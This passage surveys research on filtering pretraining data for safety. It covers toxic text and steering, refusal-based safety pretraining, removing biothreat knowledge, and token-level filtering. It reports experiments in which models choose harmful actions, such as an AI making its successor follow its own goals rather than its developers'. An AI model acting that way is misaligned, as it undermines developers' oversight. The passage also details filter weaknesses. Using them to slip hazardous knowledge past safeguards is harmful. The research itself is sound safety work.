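Longpre's team also found that toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes bad behaviour harder to correct later. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They trained two models at each share of 4chan text, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

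Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. As a model reads, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E_i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v_i* · *v_j*|,

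where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, and spreading them out evenly gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medicine, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about medicine.

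In a tiny network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of the rare concepts reduced the difference. The researchers therefore expected a model trained on more toxic text to have a less entangled representation of toxicity.

To check this in the larger models, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to identify toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a small component of the model. On average, probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on C4, a small but statistically clear difference. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more for later correction. Probe accuracy measures how well a head separates toxic from harmless text, which is related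 to entanglement but not identical to it.

The researchers then tried activation steering, which shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. It shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the last column gives loss on ordinary web text.

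| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

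The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. However, strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at equal steering strength. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. At a loss of about 2.85, it was still much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The larger increase in loss from strong steering also fits poorly with the idea that a cleaner representation of toxicity makes it easier to remove without side effects.

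The case for keeping some toxic text is stronger with direct preference optimization, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, than with supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization reduced the clean model's toxicity to 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45 and 13.02, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model scored at most about two points lower than the clean model on either test.

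Removing the 4chan text would have barely changed general ability. With the same number of training tokens, the MMLU score rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was toxic. The researchers warn that this number will differ for other models. They also chose it using the same kind of test they then used to compare methods. The toxic text came from a single forum, whereas the pages a web filter removes are more varied and usually less extreme.

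### Rephrasing and refusals

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) tested filtering alongside several ways of rewriting harmful text. Two models scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used the higher score, which favours recall over precision. Some candidate classifiers made strange mistakes. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for supposedly suggesting self-harm and exposure to radiation.

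The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the raw data, on only the pages that scored 0, and on versions of the data that added back rewritten material. A language model rephrased pages that scored 1 to 3 and explained their context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. The team then turned these dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

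All the models received the same kind of safety training and rarely complied with harmful requests afterwards. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems, which can weaken earlier safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 plus rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
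| The same plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model answer more harmful requests than training on raw data did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The five-point increase is modest, and the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The other steps brought larger improvements, but each added synthetic text written for the purpose, so they do not show that keeping the original harmful pages would have helped.

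Average scores on the ability tests hardly changed. There was little sign of the serious loss of factual knowledge that the researchers warn training only on safe pages risks. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 34.6% with filtering, and to 33.0% when the researchers added rephrased text. Rewriting a page may lose some of its details even if it preserves the subject. MMLU scores were between 27% and 29%, too close to guessing to reveal much.

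The best result in the study depends on keeping harmful text in the pretraining data. The team inserted a special marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model wrote an answer, the system discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Combined with the rewritten data, this lowered the model's rate of answering harmful requests to 8.4%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

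*Deep Ignorance* retests two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models in an appendix, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They performed similarly on tests of general ability. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it complied more readily than the unfiltered model when the prompt included examples of compliance. Filtering worked much better in the study's main experiment, which removed documents about biological threats.

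### Text about misbehaving AI

A model can also learn how AI systems are supposed to behave from stories and arguments about them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used word lists to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human intelligences, such as the fictional computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They repeated some of the remaining documents to make up for the lost tokens.

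The researchers trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents added for one model showed AI systems behaving badly, and those added for the other showed them behaving well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or the system's own.

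The table shows the share of harmful choices before fine-tuning and average scores on seven ability tests after fine-tuning. The team wrote synthetic documents that resembled the scenarios drawn from articles, but wrote none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Harmful choices, articles | Harmful choices, textbooks | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49% |
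| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | – |
| Plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Unlike in Maini's study, removing bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped much more. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they include the dangerous situation as well as the right response. Adding good examples and filtering out bad ones worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

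Filtering slightly lowered scores on the ability tests. The largest drop, from 33% to 28%, was on CUTE, which tests how well a model understands the individual characters in words. Removing text about AI seems unlikely to have caused that drop directly, and the team could not afford repeat runs to measure chance variation. The tests barely cover knowledge of AI, which this filter is most likely to weaken.

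Adding good examples throughout training lowered scores more, from 85% to 74% on the science test ARC-Easy and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Adding the examples only near the end of training avoided most of these losses but lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues consider the overall loss small and suggest that some of it comes from mixing new material into a dataset that its makers had already tuned for several of the same tests.

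Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the models. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining then made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that toxic text made a base model worse but easier to correct. However, adding bad examples only late in training could leave a model worse even after fine-tuning. The model with good examples remained the best behaved. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

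### Why knowledge may be easier to remove than behaviour

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request. Technical knowledge often appears in only a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen a particular fact may be unable to work it out. But an insult needs only common words and a hostile tone, which a model can pick up from novels, news reports and arguments online.

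Complying with a harmful request also uses much of the same ability as complying with a harmless one, so a filter cannot remove every example of following instructions without making the model useless. A model that is then fine-tuned to be helpful has to learn which requests to refuse, and it may learn this better if it has seen harmful requests before. This is an inference from the experiments, but it would explain why explicit refusals helped Maini's models more than filtering did.

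The two aims also require different things from a model. A model cannot reveal a dangerous fact it does not know, but to avoid an insult in an unfamiliar situation, it may need to recognise that a remark would be insulting. This explanation fits both the weaker toxicity detection that Longpre's team found after filtering and the success of preference training on the models whose training data included 4chan text.

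Some results count against a sharp division, because they show that filtering can change what a base model tends to do. Filtering reduced harmful choices in the experiment on text about AI, and Welbl and colleagues used it to more than halve toxic continuations of harmless openings. Many documents also contain both kinds of material. For example, a conversation in which someone explains how to write malware both shows a willingness to help and teaches the method.

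The evidence for the distinction comes mostly from comparing separate studies. The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* used multiple-choice questions to test the knowledge of 6.9-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Maini and colleagues used models a quarter of that size that had been trained to follow instructions, and tested them with requests for harmful help. A direct test would train two models from the same pool of text, removing examples of a behaviour for one and a body of knowledge for the other, then fine-tune both in the same way.

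## Removing documents about biological threats

Removing knowledge is easier to test than removing a behaviour, because researchers can ask a model questions and count the correct answers. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted models with little knowledge of biological threats that are otherwise just as capable. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot monitor how people use such a model, so the knowledge it contains matters more.

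The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of DCLM's web text. The other 50 billion were for midtraining; half were also web text, and the rest were mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough about the target subject for a filter's effect to show.

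The WMDP-Bio benchmark defined the forget domain. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, genetic methods and the history of biological weapons. The answers serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous in themselves.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The sequences used to train biological models usually come with the name of an organism, but web pages have no such label, so the team had to build a filter that recognises the subject. WMDP-Bio also comes with 24,453 scientific papers on its hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then judged whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, many of them ordinary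 medical vocabulary such as "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine".

A document fails the keyword test if it contains at least two of these terms. The team's strong filter uses only this rule and removes 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.

The second stage is a classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called ModernBERT. It checks only the documents that fail the keyword test, and it can keep them in the training data. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the original examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other kinds of text. The weak filter uses the keyword list alone in pretraining and both stages in midtraining, where it removes 4.96% of documents.

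Filtering takes little computation compared with training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, while building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10^20, or 0.83% as much. About half of that went to generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer has to do only once, so the share should be smaller for a larger training run. Filtering took a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model, probably because word searches and small classifiers use only a fraction of the chips' speed.

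### Harmless documents that fail the filter

The keyword list misses very few harmful documents. On a test set built from labelled papers, its recall was 98.0% and its precision 58.3%. When the team added web documents that the list had flagged and a language model had labelled, recall was 98.2% but precision fell to 44.0%, so 56 of every 100 documents the list discarded were harmless.

Precision on the real training data could be quite different. Hazardous documents made up more than a third of the second test set, far more than in ordinary web text, which inflates precision. But many of the harmless documents in the set were biology papers or pages that had already failed the keyword test, and these are much harder to classify correctly than pages on unrelated subjects. The researchers did not measure precision on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been too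 difficult.

One version of the two-stage filter removed a document only if the classifier scored some part of it above 0.5, which means more likely hazardous than not. That version removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the scores are about right, only one in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed was more likely hazardous than harmless.

The weak filter uses a far lower threshold, 0.0105, so it discards a document if the classifier gives any part of it about a 1% or greater chance of being hazardous. Even at this threshold, the classifier kept almost half of the midtraining documents that had failed the keyword test.

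The filters still make many mistakes. The weak filter removed a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A model can easily do without these. Other removed documents include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. Most of the midtraining documents removed were scientific papers or web pages, and the papers were often about medicine, public health and virology. The errors are therefore mostly in subjects close to biological threats, where developers could lose the most useful capability.

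### The effect on hazardous biology

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered 52.8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The strong filter reduced this to 39.9% and the weak filter to 41.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance and the weak filter removed 42%.

Some of the remaining margin has nothing to do with biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, which is better than either filtered model. When the team gave three other language models only the answer options, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. On the other 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, and the models with the strong and weak filters scored 34.7% and 33.9%.

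In a stricter test, the prompt contains only the question, so the model cannot compare the four answer options and rule out the odd ones. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusting for length. On the 1,076 questions that work in this format, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the strong filter reduced this to 24.4%, about the level of chance.

The filtered models might have scored badly because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the keyword test. Both improved by about two percentage points on the 868 harder questions, so the gap between them stayed almost the same.

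### The effect on everything else

The researchers trained models with all four combinations of the two filters. The table below shows accuracy on hazardous biology, in the format without options, and on four general tests. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the whole passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.

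| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazardous biology | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.34% | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 24.44% | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Two stages (weak filter) | 26.77% | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
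| Two stages | Two stages | 25.74% | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Keywords | 25.19% | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

The strong filter lowers the general average by half a percentage point, and the other three versions raise it. The gains come mostly from LAMBADA. Without that test, the changes in the average range from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.2. LAMBADA scores vary for reasons unrelated to biology. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on LAMBADA rather than 47.1%, and the fine-tuning on multiple-choice documents raises its score by nearly ten points.

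The clearest loss is on MMLU, where both models with keyword-only filtering in midtraining dropped about 1.7 points. This is plausible, because much of the science in the training data is in the midtraining mixture, and the keyword list removes nearly twice as much of that mixture as the two stages do. But each row in the table comes from one training run. The model with the weak filter lost only 0.1 points, while the model with two-stage filtering throughout lost 1.0, even though its filter should have spared more harmless text. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance.

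Matching the runs on training tokens also understates the harm from having less text. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, so the model made about 1.09 passes over them. That much repetition does very little harm, but a developer with a small pool of text might already be repeating it many times.

With the weak filter, the team also replaced the documents it removed from midtraining with others that the keyword test had flagged but the classifier had judged harmless, which kept the amount of science roughly constant. This is a sensible way for a developer to reduce the damage to capability, but it means the model's almost unchanged MMLU score partly reflects the added documents, which were mostly on related subjects.

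A loss seems most likely in ordinary biology. The researchers treated MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as knowledge that a model should keep, but excluded its questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the forget domain. As a result, none of the study's tests would measure weaker knowledge of medical virology as a cost, though a doctor might consider it one. The researchers claim only that there was no apparent loss in abilities outside biology. Overall MMLU scores are not very informative here because only four of the exam's 57 subjects are biological. A ten-point drop in all four would lower a model's average across subjects by only 0.7 points.

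### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested ordinary biology and chemistry more directly in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other on unfiltered data. They then tested the models on WMDP and on harmless subjects.

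The headline result is a 33% reduction in hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points, and the 33% refers to the margin above chance. The researchers calculate a relative score as

(filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%).

The filtered model scored 5.8 points above chance, compared with 8.7 for the unfiltered model, a reduction of about one third. Measuring from chance is reasonable because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. However, when the margin above chance is this small, small errors can change the percentage substantially. Both accuracies have an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If each were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as about 25% or as large as about 41%.

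By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* achieved 46% and 42% on all questions. The two studies used different models and removed different subjects, so we can't tell from these numbers which filter is better. Also, the unfiltered Anthropic model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at their chosen threshold on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, on mathematics, or in predicting prose and code. Stricter thresholds harmed chemistry and biology most, which supports the expectation that a filter harms closely related subjects first. Results in mathematics were too noisy to show a pattern. The researchers chose the threshold from several they tried, and they seem to have compared them on these same tests, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it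 would on new questions.

The researchers drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. Like *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment doesn't measure any capability lost by training on fewer documents.

Chen's team tried six ways to identify harmful text. The simplest was to search for the names of hazardous things. A more unusual method compared an ordinary language model with one trained on harmful documents. If the second model predicted a new document much better than the first, the document probably resembled the harmful ones. The most accurate method was to have a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge each document using written rules. This method had an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset,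 so the team used the small one, either alone or with the large model as a second step.

The two-step version failed, as models trained on its output did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the problem lay in the test documents, which Claude had written by answering harmless and harmful exam questions. Real web pages are more varied, so a classifier that sorts exam answers well may not sort web pages well. The F1 score was a proxy for the filter's effect on a trained model, but here it ranked the methods wrongly. The small classifier worked better alone, possibly because it had learned from labelled examples, while the large model had only a written definition of harm.

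### Whether the tests could detect a loss in advanced biology

Both studies used fairly weak models, which limits what they can show about the cost of filtering, because filtering can't remove advanced knowledge that a model would never have learned. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 72.4%. The team stopped training once its model passed 50% so that it could spend the remaining budget on filtering experiments. With more training, the unfiltered model might learn to interpret a difficult immunology paper while a filtered one could not, but comparing the weaker models would not show this difference.

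Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. They test whether a model can recognise a fact, whereas a biologist may need help planning an experiment or working out why one has failed. These tasks draw on many small pieces of knowledge, some of which appear mainly in the medical papers that the filter removes.

*Deep Ignorance* accepts much of this, acknowledging that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover. It attributes the problem to current filters rather than to filtering itself, and argues that building more accurate ones is a tractable engineering problem. In a shorter account of the work, the team reports that models whose data was filtered with a crude keyword list did about as well on most tests, despite losing roughly a tenth of their training documents. This suggested to the team that filtering too little is a more common problem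 than filtering too much. The result is good evidence about general ability but weaker evidence about medicine and virology, which the tests barely cover.

Experiments at several model sizes partly answer the objection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering suppresses unwanted knowledge more effectively as models grow, up to 1.8 billion parameters. It also reports that removing individual tokens suppresses that knowledge as well as removing whole documents does, with less harm to wanted abilities. This implies that some of the harm from removing whole documents is avoidable.

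Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* compares filtering with a method that stores each hazardous subject in a part of the model that developers can delete. The two methods performed equally well at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But even the largest of these models is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the comparison measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did real tasks.

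Larger models may need stricter filters, because a model that learns more from each document may pick up a subject from the few that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question. A stricter filter would discard more ordinary biology, so the loss of capability could grow as models become more able, even if the filter kept working. Anthropic describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" and warns that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

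The existing results therefore suggest only that, for models of this size, a developer can remove much of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures with little effect on general ability. To find out how filtering affects ability in advanced biology, researchers would need to test a stronger pair of models on tasks written by biologists, including harmless work on viruses and immunity.

Information supplied later can restore some of the missing ability. Partly for this reason, Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, argues in his series of posts *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

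### What developers disclose

Several companies say that they filter hazardous text, but few give details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models, in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing an earlier filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) reports no known case of a company describing its filtering method, the amount of data it removed and the measured effect on ability.

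Casper and colleagues similarly complain that the documents accompanying new models often omit how much data the developer removed or how much compute the filtering took. These omissions make it hard to explain why results differ. Casper and colleagues cite a safety study by OpenAI in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the size of the model, the accuracy of the filter or the amount of text it removed.

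Chen and colleagues disclose more than most researchers do, including which methods failed. But they describe the size of their main model only as "medium" and their classifier only as much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so another developer could copy the general approach but not repeat the experiment.

Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Academic and non-profit groups have fewer reasons for secrecy but can rarely afford the work. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000. The team released its models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents the filters removed. Other researchers can run new biology tests on the models, but they cannot look through the discarded text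 to see how much ordinary medicine it contains.

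## Removing single tokens instead of whole documents

A web page about an indoor farm might mention in passing that sterile growing conditions lower the risk of E. coli and salmonella. A developer who filters whole documents must either discard the page, including its text about farming, or keep it and train the model on the medical sentence too.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how often medical and non-medical text appear on the same page in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine, so half of what the filter discarded was harmless. Only 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so more than half of the collection would pass the document filter despite containing some medical text.

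Models can learn even from short passages. In 2019, Radford and others found that GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some basic French from short phrases in otherwise English pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about dangerous subjects. Biology was the closest subject to medicine that the models were meant to keep. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

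### Two ways to filter a token

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter after lunch", and the classifier labels "inserted the catheter" as medical.

With *loss masking*, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions for those three words. The model never learns to produce them, though it can still use them as context when it predicts "after". In symbols, training minimises

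−Σ_(*t* in *K*) log *p*(*x_t* | *x*₁, …, *x*_(*t*−1)),

where *x_t* is the token at position *t* and *K* is the set of positions with harmless tokens.

*Removal* uses the same formula but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the input becomes "The nurse ■ ■ ■ after lunch". This prevents the model from learning what a catheter is from the surrounding words, but it leaves gaps in the text. Both methods keep the harmless words that a document filter would discard.

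### Labelling the tokens

Existing labels for individual words are scarce, so Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme, such as pharmaceutical research. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones. The researchers then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, leaving 600.

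A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, not just "catheter".

Running the autoencoder requires the activations of a model with 9 billion parameters, which would take too much compute to collect for an entire pretraining dataset. The researchers used the autoencoder to label a sample, then used those labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier combines a language model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or computer security, and the words that show which may come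 after it.

On web pages, the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one based on ModernBERT, the type of model that *Deep Ignorance* used. The document classifier scored 0.94, but on a different task, where labelling a page as medical counts as fully correct even if half of the page is harmless.

### The effect on medicine and biology

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of each classifier so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset and measured its loss on medical and biological papers. For the same loss on medicine, the models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology.

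In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced scores to around chance on questions from two medical exams, one for entry to medical training in India and one for a medical licence in the United States. Scores on the non-medical parts of MMLU did not fall noticeably, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

Models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model on free-form answers to common health questions. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal answered that a cold involves "a lack of heat". A model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

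Once a model scores near chance, exams can't show how much more knowledge a better filter would remove. The researchers therefore also estimated a *compute slowdown*:

compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

If training a filtered model takes 100 units of compute and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text after 4, the slowdown is 25. Developers want a large slowdown in the forget domain and a slowdown of 1, meaning no extra compute, in the retain domain.

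For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model with token removal about as well as one with about 22 million. The last figure is well below 61 million, the smallest size in the main comparison, so the exact slowdown of 7,000 is uncertain.

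These numbers are also large because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means loss is 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means it is 19% higher. A 1% rise in the loss on retained text corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.2-fold.

The slowdown on medicine grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend for document filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from other text, and that larger models gain more from facts specific to the subject, which filtering removes.

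### The cost on retained text

Rathi and Radford show the slowdown on retained text only in graphs, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give some numbers in *DETER* from their own attempt to reproduce token removal. Their document filter removed 20% of tokens, and their token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss, compared with no filtering, on general web text and on the correct answers to biology and medicine exam questions.

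| Parameters | Filter | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Tokens | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
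| 1.03 billion | Documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

Filtering raises the loss on general text slightly. For example, a rise of 0.03 from a starting loss of 3 is 1%, which would be a slowdown of about 1.2 under the rule above. The comparison on general text also favours document filtering, because the test pages are ones the document filter would keep.

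In biology, the cost is much larger, and the results don't clearly support token filtering. Token filtering removed about twice as much medical ability as document filtering, but it also did roughly twice as much damage to biology ability. With either filter, each extra unit of loss on medical answers came with about 0.25 to 0.35 extra units on biology answers.

Glarou and Jaggi's result suggests that the advantage of token filtering depends on the classifier and the test. It doesn't refute the sweep by Rathi and Radford, which compared filters at equal medical loss and tested them on scientific papers rather than exam answers. Glarou and Jaggi also used a different document classifier and ran pretraining only once per setting.

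### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model with no medical knowledge may still give confident medical advice, so a developer would probably want it to refuse. Earlier work on toxicity suggests that training it to refuse could be difficult, since models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing other requests almost as often as health questions.

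The researchers suggest that a model trained with token removal can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognise by its unfamiliarity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

Unfamiliarity is a crude signal for deciding what to refuse, however. Token filtering barely affected small models' ability to tell medical text from other text, but made it much harder for them to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one of these fields and answer questions about the other. The model might also refuse harmless questions on obscure subjects, since those could be just as unfamiliar.

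### Noisy labels and stricter thresholds

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To simulate a worse one, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. Flipping 10% of them, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less.

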